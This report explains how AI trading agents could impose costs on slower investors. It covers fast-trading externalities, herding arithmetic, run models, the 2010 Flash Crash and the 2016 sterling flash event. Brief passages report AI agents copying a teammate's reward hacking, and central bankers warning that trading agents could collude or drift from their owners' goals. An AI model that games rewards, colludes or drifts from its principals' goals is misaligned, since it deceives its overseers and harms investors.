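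This kind of pressure is easier to relieve by agreement. In the second example, institutions could promise each other not to adopt, and none would gain by breaking the promise alone, whereas in the first example an institution that did so would gain 3. *The AI Layoff Trap* also distinguishes a coordination failure, which communication could resolve, from a true externality, which it could not.

Theoretical results are mixed on which case fits AI. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, trained neural networks to trade in a simulated market and measured how much an investor gained by switching to a more capable network. The gain fell by 44% as more investors upgraded, because their trades had already moved much of the analysis into the price. This suggests that upgrades are strategic substitutes. But everyone in the simulation traded at one common price, so nobody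 could lose money by leaving an out-of-date quote on an exchange. The result probably applies more to AI used for research than to AI used for speed.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes something closer to an arms race, in which investors spend more and more on AI to keep up with each other. When they all use it, the spending earns no extra return. Each investor spends more than would be best for the group, and the excess grows with the number of investors. The model relies on AI systems making similar predictions, and Meng and Chen checked it against simulations, not real trading profits.

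The 2011 draft proposes looking for complements in real markets by checking whether trading desks automate faster once many others have. A fall in the price of the technology would also speed up automation, so researchers would have to separate the two effects. This will be difficult with AI agents, whose cost is changing quickly.

### News that everyone will soon have

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) explained how information can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to society as a whole. He distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will learn in time, such as next year's weather. Discovery is finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a property of a material.

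In Hirshleifer's example, each person has 100 units of corn today. Next year each will have 200 units in one outcome, here called a good harvest, and 80 in the other, a bad harvest. People can trade claims to a unit of next year's corn. A claim that pays only after a good harvest trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and one that pays only after a bad harvest trades for 0.5. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell their 80 bad-harvest claims, which will soon be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. They can then trade those 40 units for 133 good-harvest claims and have 333 units next year instead of 200.

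The harvest is no larger, so the extra corn comes from other people. If everyone had heard the news at the same time, the price of a good-harvest claim would have risen to 0.5 and each person would have ended up with 200 units, as before. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay a good deal to have it first.

The answer changes if people can still decide what to produce. Public news of a good harvest then leads them to invest in the right things, which makes everyone better off. Private news does not have this effect, because the informed person can keep investing for a bad harvest and sell the resulting claims at the old price. Society therefore benefits from the information being spread rather than from one person having it first.

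Fast trading spreads information by moving prices, but no company would change its plans because a share price moved a few microseconds earlier, and few would because it moved a few minutes earlier. An agent that wins a race to trade on a government announcement therefore gains from something very close to foreknowledge. By contrast, if an agent finds a problem in a company's accounts that nobody else would have noticed, it has made a discovery, and its trades could warn lenders.

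Getting information first can be expensive. In slides for a 2012 talk, Biais, Foucault and Moinas mention a transatlantic cable that would cost $300 million and cut the round-trip time for a message between New York and London from 64.8 to 59.6 milliseconds. They expected only a handful of trading firms to have access.

*A dynamic limit order market with fast and slow traders* (Hoffmann, 2011, a draft of an article published in 2014) reaches a related conclusion. In its model, traders can post a price and wait, or accept a price that someone else has posted. A fast trader can change a posted price when news arrives, but only if the next trader is slow. If everyone is fast, nobody has this advantage and the market works exactly as it would if everyone were slow, so any money they all spent on speed is wasted.

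In Hoffmann's model, slow traders lose mostly because they have less bargaining power. Posting a price is risky for them, so they are more willing to accept a poor one, and fast traders offer them worse prices as a result. Fast traders can also increase trading, because they face less risk of being caught by news and can post more generous prices. This tends to happen when the share's value moves a lot. Even then, slow traders are worse off unless fast traders shift the whole market to a state with much more trading.

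### Transfers and real losses

When a fast firm makes $40 by trading on a slow trader's outdated quote, the slow trader loses $40. This transfer may be unfair, but it does not make society poorer, so a tax that prevented it would not benefit society as a whole. Economists can call slow traders' losses inefficient only if something is lost that nobody gains.

The money spent on the race is one such loss. In the first worked example, trading profits rise from 6 to 6.5 per institution as half of them adopt, but the technology costs 1.5 per institution. Slow institutions lose 1 each. Fast ones gain that money and a little more, but spend it all on technology. The engineers and cable-layers who build it could have done something useful instead of working on a contest for a fixed prize.

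Trades that never happen are another cost. In the second example, trading profits fall from 8 to 6 before anyone pays for the technology. A pension fund that needs cash decides not to sell because the price is too low, so the shares don't reach a buyer who values them more, and neither side gains. In the model of Biais and his co-authors, these lost trades are why 81 cents per trading opportunity becomes 45.

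A third possibility is harm that works only through prices, which economists call a pecuniary externality and normally ignore. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains why. If a price rises, buyers lose exactly what sellers gain. People also change how much they buy and sell, but if they were already making the best choices they could, a small change makes almost no difference to them.

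This reasoning fails when people lack information or cannot insure against risks, and at least one of these is true almost everywhere. A price change can then make an existing problem better or worse, and Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that some tax or subsidy could nearly always make everyone better off. They leave open whether a real government would choose the right one.

In a market where sellers know the quality of what they offer and buyers know only the average, any small tax that raises average quality is beneficial. Market-makers are in a similar position to these buyers because they cannot tell which of their customers are better informed. Each new fast trader makes the average customer more costly to deal with, which harms slow traders through prices, but the harm is not just a transfer.

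Later work applied these ideas to fire sales, in which people short of money have to sell assets at low prices. *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions* (Dávila and Korinek, 2016) identifies two ways such sales can be inefficient, both relevant to agents that sell quickly.

Agents' trades can impose costs on other funds through borrowing limits. Suppose a fund without agents has borrowed £90 million against £100 million of bonds, and its lender will lend at most 90% of their value. Other funds' agents sell the same bonds and the price falls by 5%. The fund can now borrow only £85.5 million against its bonds, so it has to find £4.5 million, probably by selling some of them, which pushes the price down further. The buyer gets a bargain, but the fund may have to give up investments it could have managed better than the buyer. Dávila and Korinek find that borrowers facing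 such limits generally borrow too much, because each ignores how its own forced sales would tighten the limits on others.

The second involves missing insurance. A pension fund that has to sell during a crash loses money when it needs it most, while the investor who buys cheaply may have little need for the gain. If they could have insured each other beforehand, a pound would have been worth the same to both, and the fall in price would have been only a transfer. But a young pension fund that collects more in contributions than it pays out gains from the same crash, because it is buying.

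Dávila and Korinek prove that a fire sale is neither necessary nor sufficient for inefficiency. A sharp fall in prices after many agents sell would therefore not, by itself, show that the agents had imposed an external cost. It would also matter whether the sellers and borrowers were short of money, whether they could have insured themselves, and whether useful trades or investments were lost.

### Benefits that adopters do not count

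Externalities can also be benefits. If adopters helped others more than they harmed them, there would be too little adoption, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

The main benefit of speed in the model of Biais and his co-authors is that fast institutions find trading partners more easily. Adopters receive this benefit themselves, so they already take it into account. Some adoption can still be good for society if slow institutions often fail to find a partner. In one of the 2011 draft's examples, slow institutions find a partner with probability ρ = 0.3. The share of fast institutions that is best for society is then 56%, but all institutions adopt. When ρ is above one half, the best share is zero.

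More informative prices benefit others. In Shimao's simulated market, seeing the price improved the forecasts of an outside observer with a simple model, and this improvement grew by 12.4% as AI adoption spread, because the observer could learn from the price what the advanced systems had worked out. For an observer with an advanced model, the improvement shrank by 6.8%. In Shimao's data on 58,807 quarterly earnings results of American companies, current market information, such as the share price, reduced a simple model's forecasting errors by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. These gains are small, but they go mostly to investors without the best tools.

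The same simulations also suggest a harm. An investor whose AI already predicts a company's sales from public reports gives less weight to a private clue, such as a visit to a supplier, and trades on it less. In one of Shimao's calculations, prices reflected new private information roughly 16% less precisely after investors had adopted and retrained advanced AI. Lenders and companies that use prices to learn something new would lose a little. Adopters have no reason to count either effect.

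Outside finance, *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) models households whose agents decide when to run appliances. Power costs more when many people use it at once, and the agents learn to take turns. In some versions of the model, households without agents gain more than those with them, because they pay lower prices without waiting their turn. But these agents were designed to cooperate, while a trading agent's owner wants it to buy before others do.

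*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether many agents searching at once could cause congestion that cancels out the gains from easier search. For example, if every borrower's agent asked a hundred lenders for an offer instead of three, lenders might charge for replying or respond more slowly, including to people who search by hand.

The case for an external cost is strongest for speed, where the adopter takes most of the benefit and others bear much of the cost. It is weaker for AI that analyses information, because that analysis can help non-adopters through prices.

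### Losses in other countries

A government could make adopters pay for the harm they cause, but it would probably consider only the harm to its own residents. In the first worked example, if half of the institutions are in one country and can adopt, while the other half are abroad and cannot, all of the first country's institutions adopt when there is no tax. A government that cares only about those institutions would choose a tax of 2, at which one-sixth of all institutions adopt. This is twice the best share for the two countries together, because the government ignores the losses of the slow institutions abroad.

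Two theoretical papers on bank regulation find the same kind of problem. *Multinational Banks and Financial Stability* (Clayton and Schaab) studies banks that operate in several countries and worsen fire sales in each. It finds that governments that set limits independently are too lenient with domestic banks and too strict with foreign ones. *International Financial Regulation* (Matschke, 2024) finds that countries with small banking sectors take less account of the damage from fire sales and prefer to rely on other countries' rules, so governments cannot agree on common standards.

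A government that taxes fast trading may also drive the traders away. Biais and his co-authors warned in their 2012 slides that if only one country imposed such a tax, fast firms would move to a tax haven.

Clayton and Schaab offer a partial solution. If governments tax banks instead of limiting them, each government earns revenue from foreign banks and so has a reason to care about their business, and the outcome can be the best one for the world. This works because the banks operate in the countries that tax them. A London fund whose agents sell a small country's bonds may have no office and pay no tax in that country. The British government could tax the fund, but the losses would fall on people who neither vote nor pay taxes in Britain.

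## How agents that act alike turn small news into large shocks

A single fast seller costs a slow trader a few pence, but a hundred selling on the same news can cost far more, even if each trades no faster than before. The evidence comes from theory, laboratory experiments with AI models, and the US market crash of May 2010, which involved ordinary trading programs, not AI agents.

### The arithmetic of selling together

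Suppose 100 funds hold the same bond, and each has a 10% chance of selling $10 million of it on any given day. If the funds decide independently, about ten of them sell on a typical day, so sales average $100 million. The standard deviation, a measure of how much sales vary from day to day, is

$10 million × √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = $30 million.

Sales reach $200 million on only about one day in 500.

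If all 100 funds follow the same agent, they all make the same decision. Daily sales still average $100 million, but the funds sell nothing on nine days out of ten and $1 billion on the tenth. The standard deviation rises to $300 million.

Market-makers prepare for ordinary days. If they can absorb $200 million of sales a day without much change in the price, the sales they cannot absorb average about $13,000 a day when the funds decide independently and $80 million a day when they decide together. Each fund sells $10 million on one day in ten either way, so a risk manager who checks one fund at a time would find nothing wrong, and no fund has a reason to pay for a different agent.

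Real funds would fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two funds' decisions, the standard deviation of total sales is $30 million × √(1 + 99ρ).

| Correlation between two funds | Standard deviation of total sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | $30 million |
| 0.01 | $42 million |
| 0.1 | $99 million |
| 0.5 | $213 million |
| 1 | $300 million |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in the records of two funds, but it more than triples the variation in total sales. Having more funds does not solve the problem. If 10,000 funds each sold $100,000 at a time, the standard deviation of total sales would be $3 million with independent decisions, but $95 million with a correlation of 0.1.

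### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose a minor piece of news leads many agents to sell bonds, and the price falls by 1%. The market-makers who bought from them now hold more bonds than they want. Some reach their limits and stop offering to buy, while others lower their prices, so the next sale moves the market further. The fall also forces more investors to sell, because lenders ask for more cash from funds that have borrowed against the bonds, and it triggers stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level.

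Let k be the further fall, in percentage points, that each 1% fall causes. The total fall is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) percent.

If k is 0.5, the original 1% fall becomes 2%. If market-makers withdraw and k rises to 0.8, the total fall becomes 5%. If k reaches 1, the price keeps falling until the forced sellers run out or new buyers arrive. The size of a shock therefore depends at least as much on who is still willing to buy as on the news.

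A slow investor usually reaches this market after the agents have sold. If the news was unimportant and the price recovers, a pension fund that never noticed the fall loses nothing. It loses money if its monthly sale was scheduled for that day, if the fall triggered a stop-loss order it had left with its broker, or if a lender demanded cash. If the news was important and the price stays low, the fund bears a loss that faster sellers avoided by selling early. Being slow is therefore most dangerous for investors who have to trade or have left standing orders to trade.

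### Why agents might act alike

In the 1980s, long before AI agents, many American funds used a strategy called portfolio insurance, a formula that required them to sell more shares, or futures on shares, as prices fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies dropped by 22.6%, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall the formula caused. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, see a similar danger in AI systems that share data, training methods and designs. Such agents could reach the same decision separately, without communicating. Those built on one supplier's model may share its blind spots, and an update to that model could change the behaviour of many funds on the same day.

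Different models can also receive the same data. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about $136 billion in value and regained it within minutes. Programs that scan headlines were probably among the sellers. An agent might check a second source before selling, but hackers could plant the same story in several places. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could start a run.

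Shared objectives may be the hardest cause of similar behaviour to remove. Danielsson and Uthemann describe financial firms as maximising profit on condition that they do not go bankrupt. In calm markets, this leaves room for many strategies. When a firm's survival is at risk, avoiding bankruptcy matters more than profit, and nearly every firm wants cash and the safest bonds. Two agents with different models and data would then both sell riskier assets. Human managers do the same, so agents would speed up an existing problem.

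Agents can also copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents from a group that rarely cheated when working alone did cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The experiments did not involve trading.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the risk depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how directly their decisions lead to trades and how many firms rely on the same infrastructure. Gong offers this as a framework for future research and does not test it against any actual shock. Gong expects most agents to work under human supervision in the near term, which would make agents that reach the same view less likely to all sell at once.

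### A model of runs with fast and slow investors

Danielsson and Uthemann use a global game, a type of model in which many people must each decide what to do without being sure of the facts or of what the others will do. Each investor can either stay or run, which means selling or withdrawing money. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is at least θ, the resilience of the financial system. Staying costs c, such as the cost of financing a bond, and earns b if there is no crisis. An investor who stays therefore gets b − c if there is no crisis and −c if there is one. An investor who runs gets zero either way.

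Each investor has an imprecise estimate of θ and runs if it is low enough. The investor who is exactly undecided has no idea how many others are more pessimistic, so every share of runners from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, and staying is worth θb − c on average. This is zero when

θ* = c/b.

If c is 2 and b is 5, θ* is 0.4. A system with a resilience of 0.3 would survive if everyone stayed, but it would fail because each investor expects too many of the others to leave.

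Speed changes this threshold. Suppose agents always get out when they try, whereas people succeed only with probability p, because they react late or the price has already moved. A person who fails to get out ends up in the same position as one who stayed. If μ is the share of investors who are agents, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

With the same b and c and p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when all investors are people, 0.3 when half are agents and 0.4 when all are agents. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would survive with only human investors but fail with an even mix. When it fails, everyone tries to leave. All the agents get out, but half of the people do not and lose 2 each. The non-adopters are worse off even though their own behaviour did not cause the change.

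The model also predicts more abrupt crises if agents estimate θ more accurately than people do. Better estimates leave the threshold unchanged in the simple version of the model, but they reduce mistakes on both sides of it, so fewer investors run from a sound system and fewer stay in a weak one. The partial runs that used to give a warning would disappear.

Shared information can remove the single threshold. If everyone sees the same accurate report that θ is 0.5, an investor who expects the others to stay will stay and earn 3, while one who expects them to run will run to avoid losing 2. Either expectation comes true if all investors share it, so a rumour could decide the outcome. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this more likely because agents give more weight to information they all have.

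The result depends on investors being able only to run or stay, so nobody can buy from those who are leaving. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI can calm markets as well as disturb them, depending on the size of the shock and how well the authorities have prepared. But they doubt that AI would be at its best in a crisis, because firms learn to trust it on routine tasks, where there is plenty of past data, and each crisis differs from earlier ones in ways the data do not show.

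### What AI investors do in experiments

Economists have begun to use AI systems as the investors in such models. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank (ECB), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a simulated mutual fund. The fund failed whatever the investors did if its investments were bad enough, and survived even if everyone left if they were good enough. In between, it survived only if enough investors stayed.

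One group of investors used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after every payoff. These investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund was sound, because withdrawing gave a small, certain payoff, whereas staying occasionally gave nothing. This pattern is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will also avoid cold ones.

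Suppose, for example, that staying pays 2 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.8, while withdrawing always pays 1. If a program gives its latest payoff the same weight as all its earlier payoffs combined, one failure cuts its score for staying from 1.8 to 0.9. The program then withdraws, because 0.9 is less than 1, and stops receiving the good payoffs that would correct its mistake.

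The other group used large language models, which reason from written instructions. These agents never withdrew from a sound fund. In the middle range, theory gives no single answer, so the models had no basis for choosing one. Identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do, and some stayed while others left. Fund managers could therefore face fewer complete runs but less predictable withdrawals.

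Anand and colleagues then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. The models' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action, as theory predicts. This made them more predictable, but models that all stay in a sound fund may also all leave a weak one. The Q-learning investors ignored the extra information.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, found less herding among AI agents than among people. It repeated an earlier experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset of uncertain value, but replaced the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged the results. Each trader received a private clue about the value and could see the earlier trades. Economists call it an information cascade when a trader ignores the clue and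 relies on the earlier trades instead.

The models followed their private clues in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their clues, they usually traded against the trend. Similarly, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in simulated markets did not reliably produce the large price bubbles that human traders create.

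There are two reasons to be cautious about this good news. First, the models relied too much on their own clues, since earlier trades also contain information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profits, the models entered cascades when doing so was profitable, though they still had a bias against following the crowd. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance. Second, the models had some human habits. They did well when a green clue meant that the asset was probably valuable and a red one that it was not, but gave very few rational answers when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. Models that learned from similar human writing could make the same mistake at the same time.

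The other reason is that Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to follow others. If 100 agents read the same report and sell, none has herded in this sense, but the market still receives $1 billion of sell orders. So the finding that language models resist the crowd is compatible with the warning that they might sell together. Experiments that give every trader a different clue cannot measure the effect of shared data.

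Evidence from actual funds is more limited. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (October 2024) looked at exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose investments. They replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas actively managed share funds typically did so less than once a year. Several also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. High turnover does not show that the funds trade in the same direction, because one could be buying what another sells. The funds were also too small to move the market much.

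### The Flash Crash, as slow investors met it

The best record of an automated market running out of buyers comes from 6 May 2010. At 2:32 that afternoon, when markets were already nervous, an American mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. The two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, describe the sale in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

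High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts. They held at most about 3,300, a small fraction of what was for sale, and soon began to sell. They did much of this trading with each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Trading volume rose, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. Orders to buy the futures shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's amount. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and began to recover only after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

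*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues, 2017) used the exchange's records to follow each type of trader. It classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that they kept trading as they had on the previous three days. These traders did not start the crash, but their usual practice of buying a little and selling it almost at once could not stop it. Prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders he did not intend to fill. The regulators had not mentioned him, and how much he contributed is disputed.

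The crash then spread to individual shares, where households suffered most. Many automated trading systems had built-in checks that stopped them when prices moved too far. Each check made sense for the firm that used it, but together they left the exchanges with few buyers. Wholesale firms that normally bought shares directly from brokers' customers also started sending those customers' orders to the exchanges. Exchange rules required some market-makers to post prices at all times, and these market-makers often posted placeholders, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Some sell orders reached these placeholders, so shares in companies such as Accenture sold for a penny.

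Stop-loss orders made many small investors sell at the worst time. Once a share falls to the chosen level, such an order typically becomes an instruction to sell at whatever price is available. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, estimated in a September 2010 speech that the fall triggered more than $2 billion of individuals' stop-loss orders within half an hour. If these investors sold at an average of 10% below the closing price, she said, they lost more than $200 million.

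That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm. The cut-off left some sellers with large losses. If a share had been worth $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15 was cancelled but a sale at $17 stood. More than 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, so the damage was concentrated among a small number of sellers. The cancellations also hurt some buyers. A market-maker who had bought at a very low price and quickly resold could have the purchase cancelled and still have to honour the sale, and fear of this was one reason firms stopped trading.

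The Dow Jones fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest, but ended the day down 3.2%. A household that owned shares and did nothing avoided most of the loss. The people who lost most had delegated a decision to a simple automatic rule, so they were more like users of worse technology than complete non-adopters.

### When fast traders stop buying

The Flash Crash was a single event, but Brogaard, Carrion, Moyaert and colleagues looked for a general pattern in Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018). They divided each day into ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1% with the largest price changes. On average, high-frequency trading firms supplied liquidity in these intervals by taking the other side of other traders' orders. The study found little evidence that these firms caused the price movements.

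The HFT firms gave this support only when a single share moved suddenly. When several shares moved sharply at once, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. This is probably because a market-maker who buys one falling share can offset the risk with other shares, but not when they all fall together. Trading firms also limit their total losses, and losses in several shares at once can use up that limit.

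Agents that act alike would tend to cause the second kind of movement. An agent that reads worrying news about a government's finances might sell the government's bonds, shares in the country's banks and the country's currency within a minute. Thinly traded currencies would then be among the most exposed. Fast market-makers, who have made ordinary trading cheaper for slow investors, would be least likely to help.

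### The official view in late 2026

Central banks have become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He listed herding and closer links between important markets, such as government bonds, as risks to watch.

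By April 2026, a parliamentary committee had criticized the Bank for taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal reported that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description and told the committee that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading. The Bank's tests would focus on herding.

In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, Breeden (2026) reported that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify price swings during market stress, and that the danger would grow if their goals drifted from those their owners had set. She asked whether agents could take public goals into account as well as profits, and whether markets needed something like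 a kill switch for faulty models.

One of the tests Breeden described is *Project Logos* (2026), a joint study by the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. It will compare portfolio managers run by language models with others that follow fixed rules in a simulated market. The aim is to learn how the models interpret information and react to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS announced the project in June, while it was still under way, and gave no results. The study could address the main gap in Hansen and Lee's experiment if it lets agents share information and affect each other's prices.

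Hall returned to the subject in November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Collusion differs from herding because colluding agents coordinate to make more money at others' expense, whereas agents that herd may all lose. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, the Q-learning investors coordinated on an outcome that was bad for all of them.

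Two weeks later, the Financial Policy Committee considered how agents at different institutions could affect each other, Business Quarter reported. The Bank of England wrote in its November *Financial Stability Report* that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. It described this mainly as a cyber and operational risk, and also noted that firms were becoming more connected through common technologies and suppliers.

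None of these authorities has attributed a market shock to AI agents. The closest recent example of joint selling is hedge funds' retreat from French government bonds in the second half of 2026, which the Bank did not attribute to AI. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that agents are safe, because so few yet trade without supervision.

Investigators might also struggle to recognise a shock caused by agents. American regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the Flash Crash, even though one unusually large order stood out in the records. If 100 funds' agents all sold on the same news, each order might be an ordinary $10 million sale, so no single order would stand out. European rules require trading venues to record which algorithm was behind an order, but not which AI model it used or what information the model had received.

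## Sudden currency falls in emerging markets

A flash event is a very large price move that happens, and mostly reverses, within minutes. Currencies have had several since 2010. Emerging-market currencies are exposed because much of their trading takes place abroad, when few dealers are working. The evidence comes from four episodes between 2016 and 2024, all involving ordinary trading programs, not AI agents. The best-documented episode involved the British pound, which is not an emerging-market currency.

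### How an emerging-market currency trades

Most currency trading goes through dealers, usually large banks, rather than an exchange. An importer in Johannesburg that needs dollars asks its bank for a price, and the bank trades with other dealers, either directly or on one of many electronic platforms. BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) describes a market that is still decentralised and fragmented, though more electronic than the bond market.

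According to BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), no rule requires currency market-makers to offer prices, and no automatic pause covers the whole market. Each firm sets its own limits, and its programs quote wider spreads or stop quoting when they reach them. Firms also post the same offer on several platforms and cancel the rest when someone accepts one, so the market can look deeper than it is.

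About 80% of trading in the South African rand takes place outside South Africa, according to the South African Reserve Bank's *Observations from turnover statistics in the foreign exchange market*. Worldwide, traders exchanged $72 billion of rand a day in April 2019, about 1% of all currency trading. South Africa's National Treasury (2018) found no regulatory standards for algorithmic trading in the country beyond the stock exchange's own rules. Even if South Africa adopted such standards, they would reach only part of the rand market.

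Currency trading continues around the clock on weekdays, but few dealers are active between the close in New York and the opening in Tokyo. BusinessTech's *Why the rand has been hit by ‘flash crashes’* (2019) reported that traders call this period the "witching hour". It begins at about midnight in Johannesburg.

Official figures on automation in currency trading measure different things. BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) reports that about 70% of spot trading (the immediate exchange of one currency for another) was electronic in 2019, up from 55% in 2010. Lambert's *A More Electronic FX Market* (2025) reports that the share has barely changed since. But electronic trading includes trades that a person makes by clicking on a price. Execution algorithms, the programs that large investors use to split up their orders, handled an estimated 10–20% of spot trading in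 2020, or $200–400 billion a day. That estimate excludes the market-making programs that post prices, which matter most in a sudden fall. An earlier BIS study, described in Zawya's *Speedier FX markets offer muddier signals*, found that algorithms submitted about 70% of spot orders on EBS, one of the main platforms.

Trading in emerging-market currencies is less automated. FXAlgoNews' *BIS reveals prevalence of FX execution algorithms* reported that firms in the 2020 survey used execution algorithms mostly for the heavily traded currencies of rich countries. A committee of South African market participants agreed that high-frequency pricing was more common in developed markets and noted that spreads widen more in emerging markets, according to a record on the South African Reserve Bank's website. According to BIS's *Renminbi propels the growth of EME currency trading* (2025), emerging-market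 currencies made up 29% of global trading in April 2025, up from 26% three years earlier, but the Chinese renminbi and the Hong Kong dollar accounted for most of the growth.

### Carry trades and stop-loss orders

A carry trade means borrowing in a currency with low interest rates to hold one with high rates. In early January 2016 the South African central bank's interest rate was 6.25%, while Japanese rates were close to zero. Suppose a Japanese household invested ¥100,000 of its own money, borrowed ¥900,000 and bought ¥1 million worth of rand. At 6% interest it would earn ¥60,000 a year, or 60% of its own money, if the exchange rate stayed the same.

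If the rand fell by 5% against the yen, the household would lose ¥50,000, half its stake. Brokers protect themselves by automatically closing such positions once losses reach a set level. If this broker's limit were half the stake, it would sell all the household's rand, even if the household was asleep. When many households hold the same position, these sales set off the selling loop described earlier.

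Borrowing can also turn a temporary fall into a permanent loss. Suppose the rand falls by 8% and then recovers to 2% below its starting price. A household that bought ¥100,000 of rand without borrowing loses ¥2,000. The household that borrowed loses ¥80,000 if its broker sells at the lowest price.

Professional carry traders often divide the interest gap by the exchange-rate swings they expect. A gap of 6 percentage points and expected swings of 12% a year give a ratio of 0.5. If expected swings double, the ratio halves, and the trade looks much worse even though interest rates haven't changed. Carry traders therefore tend to exit their trades at the same time when expected swings rise.

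### Thirty-eight seconds in sterling

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. The BIS reconstructed the fall from the records of a Thomson Reuters currency platform and the CME futures exchange in Chicago.

| British time | Price of £1 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | $1.26 | Heavy selling begins |
| 00:07:11 | $1.249 | Traders have exchanged £252 million on the Reuters platform in eight seconds, mostly by selling pounds; spreads have hardly changed |
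| 00:07:15 | $1.24 | The CME pauses sterling futures for ten seconds, and spreads on the Reuters platform widen sharply |
| 00:07:34 | $1.20 | Several platforms have no orders to buy pounds left |
| 00:07:41 | $1.149 | The lowest trade on the Reuters platform |
| 00:20 | About $1.23 | The price settles 2.2% below its starting point |

Trading stayed orderly for about the first 12 seconds, even though the pound was falling fast, and became disorderly when market-makers withdrew. Their programs typically widen their quotes as prices become more volatile, then stop quoting when losses reach a limit or when incoming prices look wrong or out of date. Some relied on prices from the CME, so the pause there probably made it harder for them to quote. Firms that base their quotes on those of other firms can then drop out too.

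Both people and trading programs withdrew from the market. Some firms stopped dealing by telephone before they switched off their electronic prices. The staff on duty in Asia at that hour often had less experience trading sterling and were allowed to take less risk. Firms stayed out for two to 30 minutes, and many programs could not restart until a manager approved. Many institutions told the BIS that they were content to have withdrawn, although they could have profited from buying pounds at the lowest prices.

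Selling continued after the buyers had gone, partly because dealers were protecting themselves against options they had sold. Suppose a dealer has sold a client the right to sell £100 million at $1.22. The dealer might hedge by selling £20 million while the pound is at $1.26, and need to have sold £50 million in total by the time it reaches $1.22. The price fall alone leads the dealer to sell another £30 million, sometimes through a program that does not adjust for how few buyers are left. The BIS estimated that option hedging and clients' orders, including stop-losses, could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion during the fall, compared with total trading of just over £2 billion on the two venues in those ten minutes. This pressure to sell stopped growing at about the price where the pound stopped falling.

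Early reports attributed the fall to a *Financial Times* article about France's demands over Brexit, but the article appeared ten seconds after the fall began and contained nothing new. Market participants also suggested a typing error, deliberate manipulation or selling by Asian households, without firm evidence. No major bank suffered a material loss, and the fall hardly spread to other markets.

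### Who a currency fall catches at home

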